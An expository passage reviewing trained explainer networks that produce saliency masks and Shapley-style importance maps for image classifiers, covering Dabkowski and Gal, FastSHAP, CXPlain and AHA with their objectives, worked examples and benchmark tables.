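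A single mask can hide other regions that would also be sufficient for the network to classify the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images that contained several sufficient regions. I-GOS and Grad-CAM maps did not help them significantly. A diagram showing several sufficient regions, and what happened when parts of them were missing, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, although people took 70% longer to answer. The diagram came from Shitole and colleagues' search on a 7 by 7 grid, which also found smaller sufficient regions than I-GOS did. Testing combinations of cells directly works better than gradient descent on a grid this coarse.

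Dabkowski and Gal also object that a mask optimised for one image overfits to it. A full-resolution mask has 50,176 adjustable values and only one photograph to fit, so it can exploit details that have little bearing on how the classifier treats similar photographs. Random shifts, noise and crops reduce this problem by making the mask work on many versions of the picture, but these versions all come from the same photograph. A strong smoothness penalty also helps, but it produces the blurry, imprecise masks that Dabkowski and Gal wanted to avoid.

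## Networks trained to predict masks

Dabkowski and Gal wanted masks that reflect how a classifier behaves in general, so they trained an explainer to produce them. When an optimiser fits a mask to one photograph, the unknowns are the mask values themselves. For an explainer, the unknowns are the network's weights $\theta$, and training looks for the weights that work best on average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[ L\big(E_\theta(x, c)\big) \Big].$$

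Here $E_\theta(x, c)$ is the explainer's mask for image $x$ and class $c$, and $L$ is low for a good mask. Backpropagation runs from the class score through the frozen classifier to the mask, as in per-image optimisation, and then into the explainer's weights.

### Dabkowski and Gal's objective

The objective for a single mask has four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m) - \log p_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big) + \lambda_3\, p_c\big(\Phi(x, 1 - m)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

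$\mathrm{TV}$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values and keeps the mask smooth. $\mathrm{AV}$ is the average mask value and keeps it small. The third term favours a sufficient region, since it is low if the classifier still recognises the class when only the masked region remains. The fourth favours a destroying region, since it is low if the classifier no longer recognises the class when that region is removed.

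Dabkowski and Gal set $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. Because the exponent $\lambda_4$ is small, removing the last traces of evidence still lowers the loss noticeably. Cutting the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the fourth term by 0.63, compared with 0.045 if the exponent were 1.

The other two weights are $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, which make little sense with the formula as printed. In a mask of 56 by 56 cells, the smoothness term for a sharp-edged square 20 cells wide would be 800, while the fourth term can never exceed 5. A mask that keeps the entire image would be penalized by only 0.001. The software presumably scales the terms that these two weights multiply differently, so anyone reimplementing the method has to tune the weights again.

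### The explainer and its class selector

The explainer is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid, adding finer features from the shrinking half at each step. Dabkowski and Gal use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the encoder, which is the shrinking half, and keep its weights fixed. The encoder reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid with a feature vector $v_{ij}$ at each position.

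The class enters at this point. The explainer learns one vector $e_c$ per class and multiplies the features at each position by a number between 0 and 1:

$$y_{ij} = v_{ij}\; \sigma(v_{ij} \cdot e_c), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The features keep 95% of their size if $v_{ij} \cdot e_c = 3$ and 5% if it is $-3$. This gives a rough location for the class, which the later layers refine. After three doublings, the grid is 56 by 56. The last layer outputs two numbers $a$ and $b$ per cell, and the mask value is $|a| / (|a| + |b|)$, because an ordinary sigmoid did not train properly. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the mask fourfold in each direction. The finished map's 50,176 values all come from 3,136 cells, each about 4 pixels wide.

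Most ImageNet photographs have one dominant object, and its class is the label. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct label during training, the explainer learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object. They therefore supplied a false label 30% of the time and applied only the area term in those cases, so the best output was an empty mask. With this change, the explainer returns an empty mask for "Irish setter" when the photograph has no such dog, and when given "desk", it leaves a cat on the desk out of the mask.

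Training does not use the classifier in the false-label cases. It pushes the mask for a wrong class towards zero even if the classifier gives that class a substantial probability. An empty map therefore does not show that the classifier found no evidence for the class.

Dabkowski and Gal choose between two fills, blur and a noisy random colour, with equal probability each time they compute the objective. They report that this greatly improved the masks because the explainer could not adapt to one particular fill.

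### Localisation, crops and speed

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate explainer for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet images. These are the results for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. Excitation backpropagation is another method with a modified backward pass.

| Map or box | Localisation error (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |
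| Centred box, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Optimised mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 43.1% | not reported |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Trained explainer | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Box drawn by a person | 0.0% | 0.284 |

A network trained on boxes drawn by people had an error of 34.3%, so the explainer comes close without them, though it does receive the correct class. The figures for the older methods come from Fong and Vedaldi, who tried several ways of turning each map into a box. Chang and colleagues measured 52.1% for the gradient, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

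The crop score is better evidence about the classifier, because it depends on whether the classifier recognises the cropped region. The explainer's crops score nearly as well as the boxes people drew, and clearly better than crops from the gradient. Each map takes less than 10 milliseconds to compute.

Some masks, such as those for "ski" and "bearskin" (a tall fur hat), include part of the object's surroundings. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that the classifier needs this evidence because these objects would be hard to recognise alone.

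### One mask per class in a single pass

Dabkowski and Gal's explainer handles one class at a time. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues trained an explainer that outputs a mask for every class in a single forward pass. They used DeepLabV3, an architecture for labelling each pixel with an object class, and trained it from scratch so that it would learn nothing from human-drawn outlines. The classifiers being explained were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, fine-tuned on VOC-2007 and COCO-2014, two collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

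During training, the mask $m$ is the pixelwise maximum of the masks for all classes present in the photograph, and $n$ is the pixelwise maximum of the masks for the absent classes. The objective again has four terms. The first penalizes wrong labels from the classifier on $x \odot m$, the second applies to the background, $x \odot (1 - m)$, and the other two keep $m$ and $n$ small and smooth.

Stalder and colleagues maximise the entropy of the background's class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Dabkowski and Gal's fourth term only penalises a high probability of the target class, so a mask can satisfy it by making the background look like something else. For example, if the target is the first of three classes, probabilities of $(0.05, 0.9, 0.05)$ would nearly satisfy that term, although the classifier is confident of the second class. The entropy term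 would penalise this mask, because the entropy is 0.39, well below the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

The area term penalises the average value of $m$ and $n$. It also sets a minimum and a maximum area for the mask of each class that is present. Take a mask of four pixels with sorted values $(0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2)$, a minimum of one pixel and a maximum of three. The minimum means the largest value should be 1, and it is 0.2 too low. The maximum means the fourth value should be 0, and it is 0.2 too high. The second and third values add nothing, so the penalty is $(0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.1$. Extremal perturbations use a similar comparison to force one exact area, whereas a range allows for objects of different sizes.

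Stalder and colleagues compared the merged masks with hand-drawn outlines on 210 VOC and 1,000 COCO photographs. Pixel accuracy measures agreement with the outline over the whole image, and overlap is the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by their combined area. For the row with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, Stalder and colleagues trained their own architecture on that objective.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16: accuracy | VOC, VGG-16: overlap | COCO, ResNet-50: accuracy | COCO, ResNet-50: overlap |
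|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.3% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Whole image | 33.7% | 33.7% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.5% | 28.8% | 67.3% | 24.8% |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.9% | 35.0% | 56.9% | 29.8% |
| iGOS++ | 70.2% | 24.1% | 69.6% | 21.6% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 59.6% | 39.9% | 41.4% | 30.8% |
| Stalder and colleagues | 74.6% | 38.0% | 65.3% | 27.4% |

On VOC, Stalder and colleagues' explainer has the best accuracy and nearly the best overlap. On COCO with ResNet-50, an empty mask has better accuracy than the explainer, and a mask of the whole image has better overlap. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that this combination was the hardest to train. The explainer's maps sometimes had a spurious bright area along the top of the image, especially for "person". An explainer that works for one classifier and dataset may therefore not work as well for another.

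The masks separate the classes well. In VOC photographs containing a cat, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73% for the intact image, 61% with only the cat mask visible and 6% with only the dog mask visible. For RISE, the last two figures were 50% and 42%. With 20 classes, 6% is close to chance, so the dog masks probably contained almost nothing. This is expected, because training pushes the masks of absent classes towards zero, and it is little evidence about whether the classifier responded to anything dog-like in the cats.

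The trained network produced all 210 VOC masks for VGG-16 in 8 seconds, compared with 75 minutes for RISE and almost six hours for extremal perturbations. Training the network took up to 12 hours for VOC and up to two days for COCO.

### Training against many classifiers

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, change what the map is meant to show. Suppose every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier may use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A faithful map for either would mark half of the evidence. Żołna and colleagues want all of it, so they look for the explainer with the best average score over all possible classifiers,

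$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_f \big[ S(m, f) \big],$$

giving more weight to classifiers that do well on the masked images. For one classifier, $S$ is the entropy of its output after the marked pixels are removed, minus a penalty on the mask's area.

Nobody can average over all classifiers, so training alternates between the classifier and the explainer. The classifier trains on intact images and on images with the marked pixels removed. The explainer trains against a classifier drawn from a pool of the current version and up to 30 earlier ones. If the mask covers only the left copy, the classifier learns to use the right one, and the explainer must then cover both.

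The resulting localisation error was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same explainer trained against one fixed classifier. An explainer trained on only half of the ImageNet classes had an error of 40.0% across all 1,000. It had evidently learned to find objects in general, including kinds that were not in its training data.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a map from a network trained against a pool of classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. In their controlled comparison on held-out ImageNet images, training against a pool lowered the localisation error from 36.1% to 33.2% but worsened the crop score from 0.04 to 0.11. A map of everything that any classifier could use will cover more of the object. It would not show whether a particular classifier relies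 on snow to recognise polar bears, since it would mark the bear either way.

### One network for all images as a regulariser

Dabkowski and Gal argue that the explainer acts as a regulariser, making some masks easier to produce than others even without a penalty. For 250,000 training images it has to output 784 million cell values, far more than it has weights, so it cannot store a separate solution for each image. An adversarial mask exploits the signs of the classifier's gradient, which vary between images, so the explainer would have to infer them from each image to produce such masks. A rule such as "cover the dog's face" is easier to learn and lowers the objective on thousands of images.

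Sharing the network is not enough by itself. Żołna and colleagues' comparison explainer was also shared across all of ImageNet, and its 53.5% error is worse than that of a centred box. Removing the pixels it marked made most classifiers fail, but accuracy rose dramatically when the gaps were filled from the surrounding pixels, so the masks had disrupted the classifiers while leaving much of the evidence in place.

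That explainer had no smoothness penalty, random fills or sufficiency term. Dabkowski and Gal used all three and reached an error of 36.7% with a fixed ResNet-50, although their architecture also differed. Phang and colleagues tested the sufficiency term separately. With a fixed classifier, adding it to a term that maximises the entropy of the prediction on the rest of the image lowered the error from 39.7% to 35.7%. Sharing seems to make adversarial masks harder to learn, but the objective must still avoid rewarding them.

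Sharing also helps to explain why the maps are sharp, because the explainer works with a weaker smoothness penalty than per-image optimisation needs. The trade-off between score and area then pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. If raising $m_i$ improves the score term at a rate $g_i$ and increases the area penalty at a rate $\lambda$, its contribution to the objective is roughly $(\lambda - g_i)\, m_i$. The best value is 1 if $g_i > \lambda$ and 0 otherwise. Phang and colleagues found that most of their explainers produced values close to 0 or 1.

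A sharp edge in the mask can come from the photograph, because a U-Net passes fine features, including visible contours, directly to its output layers. Those features may have little to do with what the classifier uses. When Phang and colleagues gave their explainer only the classifier's earliest layer, a 56 by 56 grid, the localisation error was 48.2%. With only the last layer, a 7 by 7 grid, it was 37.9%. The information about which region matters is mostly coarse, so a mask that follows the outline of a dog's fur is not evidence that the classifier relies only on the pixels inside that outline.

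### Images, labels and gradients

Training requires images like those the explainer will later receive, but it may not need many. Phang and colleagues trained an explainer against a pool of classifiers with 10 images for each of the 1,000 classes and got an error of 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 125 images for each of 100 classes gave a worse result. Their explainer has only two convolutional layers and takes the classifier's internal features as input, so the classifier has already done most of the object recognition.

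Training the explainer also requires a class for each image. Stalder and colleagues use the true labels, partly so that the explainer also learns masks for objects the classifier misses. They assume that the classifier makes few errors on its training images. If it classifies a husky as a wolf, training on the true label produces a mask that supports "husky", even though the classifier predicted "wolf". They note that their explainer may sometimes have learned to detect objects better than the classifier. In other cases it followed the classifier's mistakes. For one photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a score of more than 60%, and the explainer returned a clear bottle mask.

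*T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) trains an explainer on the classifier's own predictions, which suits explaining why the classifier gave a particular answer. The explainer takes features from three of the classifier's layers, and the largest of these feature grids sets the map's resolution, which is 14 by 14 for the transformer ViT-B/16. On VGG-16, masking images with the complete maps lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 9.3%, compared with 8.7% for RISE. When only the highest-scoring half of the pixels was used, the drop was 36.5%, compared with 42.4% for RISE. T-TAME therefore achieved results similar to RISE's with a single pass instead of thousands of random masks.

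All these methods need the classifier's gradients during training, not just its outputs, even though several of the papers have "black box" in their titles. After training, Dabkowski and Gal's explainer can run without the classifier, but the explainers of Phang and colleagues and of Ntrougkas and colleagues still need its internal features.

### Masks for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50

A faithful explainer's masks should change when the classifier changes. Dabkowski and Gal's localisation errors were 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the three, had larger and stronger masks than the other two, whose masks were very similar.

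The AlexNet result shows that the classifier influences the masks, since the three explainers had the same design and training procedure. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that a weaker classifier needs more evidence. The fixed weights in the objective may also contribute. If AlexNet's confidence keeps rising as more of the object becomes visible, the objective favors a larger mask despite the area penalty, even when a smaller one would be enough for the correct answer. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) changed these weights in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* and obtained masks for a ResNet-18 that ranged from a small part of a dog to the whole animal. They give only example images, but these show that mask size depends partly on the weights the researcher chooses.

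The similarity between GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 is harder to interpret. The two classifiers may use the same pixels, but both explainers have the same frozen ResNet-50 encoder and learned from photographs in which the labelled object is usually the best evidence. They could therefore produce similar masks even if the classifiers differed in detail. Localisation errors cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use photographs on which the two classifiers disagree, or classifiers trained to rely on different cues.

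A later experiment suggests that learned maps are less specific to one classifier than maps optimised for each image. Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer to rank pixels for ViT-B/32, then applied it to ViT-B/16. The difference between its insertion and deletion scores fell by 9%, compared with 24% for a method that optimises a ranking for each image. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32, the losses were 5.5% and 13.6%. The researchers present this as an advantage, since a related classifier may not need a new explainer. However, because an explainer can score well on a classifier it was not trained on, a good score is weak evidence that it has captured what distinguishes one classifier from another.

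Dabkowski and Gal recognised that a pretrained encoder might introduce its own biases. For CIFAR-10, they trained an explainer from random weights, without a pretrained encoder, and its masks still showed recognisable objects. The pretrained encoder therefore cannot be the only source of good-looking masks, but they left open how the explainer's own biases affect its maps.

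## Networks trained to predict importance scores

Some explainers output a number for each part of the image instead of a mask, which marks a region but doesn't divide the class score among the parts. The meaning of each number depends on what the network learned to reproduce. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of training these explainers. In regression-based amortisation, a slower method first computes maps for the training images, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Objective-based amortisation trains the explainer without such maps, by minimising a loss that is lowest when the explainer's output is right.

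CXPlain is trained by regression to predict the effects of removing regions. FastSHAP and AHA, like Dabkowski and Gal's mask explainer, are instead trained to optimize an objective that evaluates the explanation. FastSHAP's loss is lowest when its outputs equal the Shapley values, while AHA trains directly on the deletion and insertion scores.

### Imitating the effect of removal

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, remove one region of a training image at a time and record how much the classifier's loss rises. If $\varepsilon$ is the loss on the intact image and $\varepsilon_{-i}$ the loss without region $i$, the target for that region is its share of all the increases:

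$$\omega_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{-i} - \varepsilon}{\sum_j (\varepsilon_{-j} - \varepsilon)}.$$

The explainer outputs a share $a_i$ for each region, and training minimises the divergence $\sum_i \omega_i \log(\omega_i / a_i)$, where $\omega_i$ are the target shares. If removing each of three regions in turn raises the loss by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the targets are 60%, 30% and 10%. Increases of 6, 3 and 1 would give the same targets, so a map cannot show how much the regions mattered in absolute terms.

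These targets are rescaled occlusion values, so they have the same problem with redundant evidence. For the two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, removing either pixel leaves the loss unchanged, and the formula gives 0/0. A region whose removal lowers the loss would get a negative share, which the explainer cannot output because its last layer is a softmax. The loss also depends on the true label, so the targets can describe a class that the classifier did not predict.

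Computing the targets for $N$ images with $p$ regions each takes $N(p + 1)$ forward passes. Schwab and Karlen used regions of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image has 196 regions and needs 197 passes. All 1.2 million ImageNet training images would need 236 million passes, which would take nearly three days at a thousand per second. With single pixels as regions, it would take almost two years, and most of the effects would be too small to be useful.

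Schwab and Karlen's own test was much smaller. They trained a network to tell gorillas from zebras, then masked the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest in 100 test photographs. Masking the pixels chosen by CXPlain lowered the classifier's confidence more than masking those chosen by LIME, the next best method, even though LIME used 10,000 masked copies of each image. Training the explainer took about six minutes, not counting the time to compute the targets. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP gave considerable importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain concentrated on the animal. Schwab and Karlen regard this as a sign of quality, but the picture alone doesn't show whether the classifier used the wall.

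Training several explainers, each on a random resample of the training images, also makes it possible to estimate how uncertain each importance value is. The median of their predictions is used as the map, and the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles as the uncertainty. On handwritten digits, pixels with a wide spread tended to have larger errors in rank even with only five explainers, and the correlation was stronger with a hundred. The spread is useful because a single explainer's map is equally crisp whether or not it is right. But all the explainers are trained to imitate the same targets, so comparing them cannot reveal errors in the targets.

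### Training on noisy targets

Exact Shapley values for 196 regions would take $2^{196}$ forward passes per image, so no one can compute them as training targets. Covert and colleagues show that rough estimates will do, provided they are right on average. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true values for image $x$, $\tilde\phi(x)$ a noisy estimate and $\hat\phi(x)$ the explainer's output. If the estimate is unbiased, then

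$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi(x) - \tilde\phi(x) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi(x) - \phi(x) \rVert^2 + \text{noise}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the explainer, so the output that best fits the noisy estimates is also closest to the truth. Suppose a region's true value is 0.3 and its estimates are 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The number with the smallest average squared error against these estimates is 0.3, although no estimate equals it.

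Each training image needs only one noisy estimate because a single explainer is fitted to all the images. If a hundred similar photographs have nearly the same true values, fitting them together averages their errors and reduces the noise about tenfold. Noise slows training, but training for longer does not correct bias. SGD-Shapley, which is known to be biased, produced poor explainers, as expected from the theory.

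Their main experiment used Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and a vision transformer with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. They compared every result with KernelSHAP run on a million masks per image. An explainer trained on estimates from 512 masks was far more accurate than those estimates. Its error was about the same as that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks.

They also compared the two approaches using equal total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 masks per image, while the explainer's training targets used 2,257 to leave room for the training itself. The explainer had the lower error at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. The same approach worked less well for LIME, because the scale of LIME's values varies from image to image.

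Chuang and colleagues warn that a trained explainer may lose accuracy because it learns a general pattern instead of fitting each instance. In their example, a table of census data with 13 features, SHAP with 4,000 samples took 0.99 seconds per person and had an error of 0.0021. An explainer called CoRTX was about 6,600 times faster, at 0.00015 seconds, but its error was more than three times as large, at 0.007. A sampling method keeps getting more accurate as it uses more masks, while a trained explainer's error is fixed. The explainer is therefore more accurate when there is little compute for each image, and sampling is more accurate when there is enough.

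Noisy targets take little compute to produce, partly because the grid is coarse. The estimators that Covert and colleagues tested include one that averages over random orders of adding the regions. A single order takes 197 forward passes when the regions are 196 patches, but would take 50,177 if they were the individual pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

### FastSHAP's loss

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid estimating Shapley values for the training images at all. They start from the least-squares problem that KernelSHAP solves for each image. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in $S$ remain, and $v(\varnothing)$ the score when none do. The Shapley values are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that minimise

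$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing),$$

where the probability of drawing $S$ is proportional to its KernelSHAP weight. FastSHAP replaces the unknown numbers with the outputs of a network and averages over images and classes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\; \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(v_{x,c}(S) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x, c; \theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

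The formula contains scores for masked images but no Shapley values. To see why minimising it still leads to them, take any output $\hat\phi$ that has the right sum. For one image and class, the loss works out as

$$C + \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2,$$

where $C$ is the loss at the true Shapley values and $\kappa$ is the probability that $S$ contains one particular region and lacks another. Neither depends on $\hat\phi$. Lowering the loss therefore always brings the output closer to the Shapley values, even though nobody knows what they are.

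In the two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, $S$ is either pixel with probability 1/2, and the score is 1 in both cases. An output of $(0.7, 0.3)$ has a loss of $\tfrac12(0.3^2 + 0.7^2) = 0.29$. At the true values $(0.5, 0.5)$, the loss is 0.25. The difference of 0.04 equals $\kappa = 1/2$ times the squared distance between the two outputs, which is 0.08.

Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained with enough data and perfect optimisation, outputs exact Shapley values. The proof requires the outputs to sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing)$. To enforce this, they calculate how far the sum is from that value and spread the difference equally over all the regions.

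For images, however, they leave this step out. In the two-pixel example, the loss then reaches its minimum of zero at $(1, 1)$, although the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$. In general, dropping the condition shifts the best value of every region by the same amount, because the distribution of the random sets is symmetric across regions. The ranking of the regions stays the same, but the values no longer add up to the score. The equal correction would restore the Shapley values and would require two more forward passes per map.

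The scores $v(S)$ come from a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to give the same output for a masked image as the original gives for the intact image. To reduce noise in training, Jethani and colleagues compute the loss for all classes at once and pair each random set with its complement.

FastSHAP's accuracy could be checked directly only on tabular data, which has few features. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single forward pass. More efficient sampling methods needed at least 200.

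### Imagenette on a 14 by 14 grid

For images, Jethani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 explainer that outputs a 14 by 14 grid for each class. They tested the maps on 1,000 Imagenette photographs by removing or adding the highest-ranked cells first. Another network, trained on randomly masked images, classified the altered photographs, and they recorded how often its prediction matched the original classifier's. Exclusion is the area under the resulting curve when cells are removed, and inclusion is the area when they are added. KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's surrogate, while plain KernelSHAP fills removed cells with zeros.

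| Method | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion (higher is better) | Minutes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| CXPlain | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

FastSHAP is clearly better than KernelSHAP-S on exclusion and slightly worse on inclusion. The gap in inclusion is wider on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where FastSHAP scores 0.78 and KernelSHAP-S scores 0.86. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values for the same surrogate, so exact estimates would have given the same ranking and scores. At least one method must therefore be fairly inaccurate, but we can't tell which from these scores.

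KernelSHAP-S maps look noisy, which probably hurts exclusion more than inclusion. Scattered cells reveal bits of the whole picture, and the testing network learned from such scattered bits, whereas FastSHAP's smoother maps remove the object in one piece. If this explains the difference, some of FastSHAP's lead on exclusion comes from the shape of its maps rather than from more accurate Shapley values. Later experiments by Covert and colleagues support FastSHAP more directly because they measured the distance to nearly converged Shapley values. Both FastSHAP and their noisy-target explainer were much more accurate than KernelSHAP with the same amount of computation.

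CXPlain used the same network architecture as FastSHAP and did worse on both measures. This suggests that the effect of removing one region at a time is a poorer training target than the effects of removing many together. FastSHAP has less of an advantage over Grad-CAM, which has almost the same exclusion score and needs no training.

With a quarter of the 9,469 training images, FastSHAP still did better than most of the other methods, and with a tenth it remained competitive.

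### Making deletion and insertion trainable

AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), the explainer from Schinagl and colleagues, is hard to train because the deletion and insertion scores depend only on how pixels are ranked by importance. A small change in a pixel's importance usually doesn't change the ranking, so the derivative is zero, and when the ranking does change, the scores jump.

AHA therefore replaces the order with a soft version that changes gradually. For $K$ values $a_1, \dots, a_K$, it sets up evenly spaced positions $p_j = (K - j + 1)/K$, from 1 for first place down to $1/K$ for last. It then computes how well each value fits each position:

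$$L_{ij} = \frac{-(a_i - p_j)^2 + \text{noise}}{\tau}.$$

The noise lets training try different orders, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the ranking is. AHA exponentiates this table and rescales its rows and columns in turn, 30 times, so that each sums to about 1. Each entry is then the share of position $j$ that goes to item $i$. Adding up each item's shares of the first $k$ positions gives a soft mask of the top $k$ items.

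With two regions, the arithmetic fits in a few lines. Let their values be 0.9 and 0.2, let the positions be 1 and 0.5, and ignore the noise. At $\tau = 1$, the first region gets a share $q$ of first place, where

$$\frac{q}{1 - q} = \exp\left(\frac{(0.9 - 0.2)(1 - 0.5)}{\tau}\right) \approx 1.42,$$

so $q$ is about 0.59. The first deletion step removes 59% of the first region and 41% of the second. If the gap between the two values grows from 0.7 to 10, $q$ rises to 0.993 and the mask is almost as sharp as a hard one. Raising the first value always removes a little more of the first region, which gives the explainer a usable gradient. It also rewards clear differences between important and unimportant regions, which the ordinary scores ignore.

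The loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score. Its gradient passes through the frozen classifier and the soft ranking into the explainer.

### Why AHA ranks regions during training

Ranking all 50,176 pixels would require a table with 2.5 billion entries for each image, and an exact deletion or insertion curve would need a forward pass for every pixel. Schinagl and colleagues also expected an explainer trained on single pixels to find patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, as adversarial masks do.

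In training, AHA therefore averages its map over a grid and ranks the cells. The grid has between 7 and 28 cells per side, chosen at random for each step and shifted by a random offset. Each curve uses only 16 steps. A further penalty discourages isolated peaks.

The map has one value per pixel, but training never tests the removal of anything smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. The random offsets provide some information about where evidence lies within a block, but most of the finer detail must come from the explainer itself, which combines a frozen DINOv3 image encoder with a trained decoder. A sharp outline in an AHA map is therefore no better evidence of what the classifier uses than one in a map from Dabkowski and Gal's explainer.

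Finer cells helped, with diminishing returns. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.671 with a fixed 7 by 7 grid, 0.698 with 14 by 14 and 0.710 with 28 by 28. Random grid sizes gave 0.715. The temperature had little effect.

AHA can also refine a map by training the decoder for a few more steps on the image being explained, with the same loss and no noise. This is per-image optimisation again, but it starts from a good guess. The refinement needs the classifier's gradients, which the basic version uses only during training.

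### AHA's results on ViT-B/16

The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred fills. The other methods tested include several designed for vision transformers. LeGrad uses the gradients of attention scores, TIS removes sets of patches, ViT-CX measures how patches affect the output, and MDA searches for the best ranking of patches for each image separately. The drop in the fourth column is how much the class probability falls on average when the image is multiplied by the map.

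| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Drop after masking (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 20.4% | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
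| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

Without refinement, AHA scores slightly better than TIS on deletion and worse on insertion, and takes about one seventieth of the time. With three refinement steps, it scores better on both. This lead is less impressive because refinement optimises nearly the same scores on the test images. TIS still has a smaller drop after masking, but that measure favours maps that keep more of the image, since a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact and causes no drop.

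AHA's advantage also depends on the classifier. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, it had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 vs. 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 vs. 0.627). Refinement raised its insertion score to 0.608, still below Grad-CAM's.

### Scores AHA was not trained on

An explainer trained on two scores should do well on them, so Schinagl and colleagues also used other tests. MAS is a version of insertion and deletion that considers the size of the values as well as their order. The MAS and ROAD results are for ViT-B/16 on 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognised confidently. The last column compares the maps for ViT-B/32 with outlines of the objects.

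| Method | MAS, insertion minus deletion | ROAD, least minus most important first | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.174 | 0.463 | 0.535 |
| TIS | 0.230 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| MDA | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| AHA | 0.471 | 0.555 | 0.667 |

Higher is better in every column. AHA ranks first or second in each, so its success is not limited to the fills used in its training. But MAS and ROAD still remove pixels in order of importance, so they closely resemble the training objective. The overlap with objects is more independent of that objective, but it measures localisation rather than what the classifier uses.

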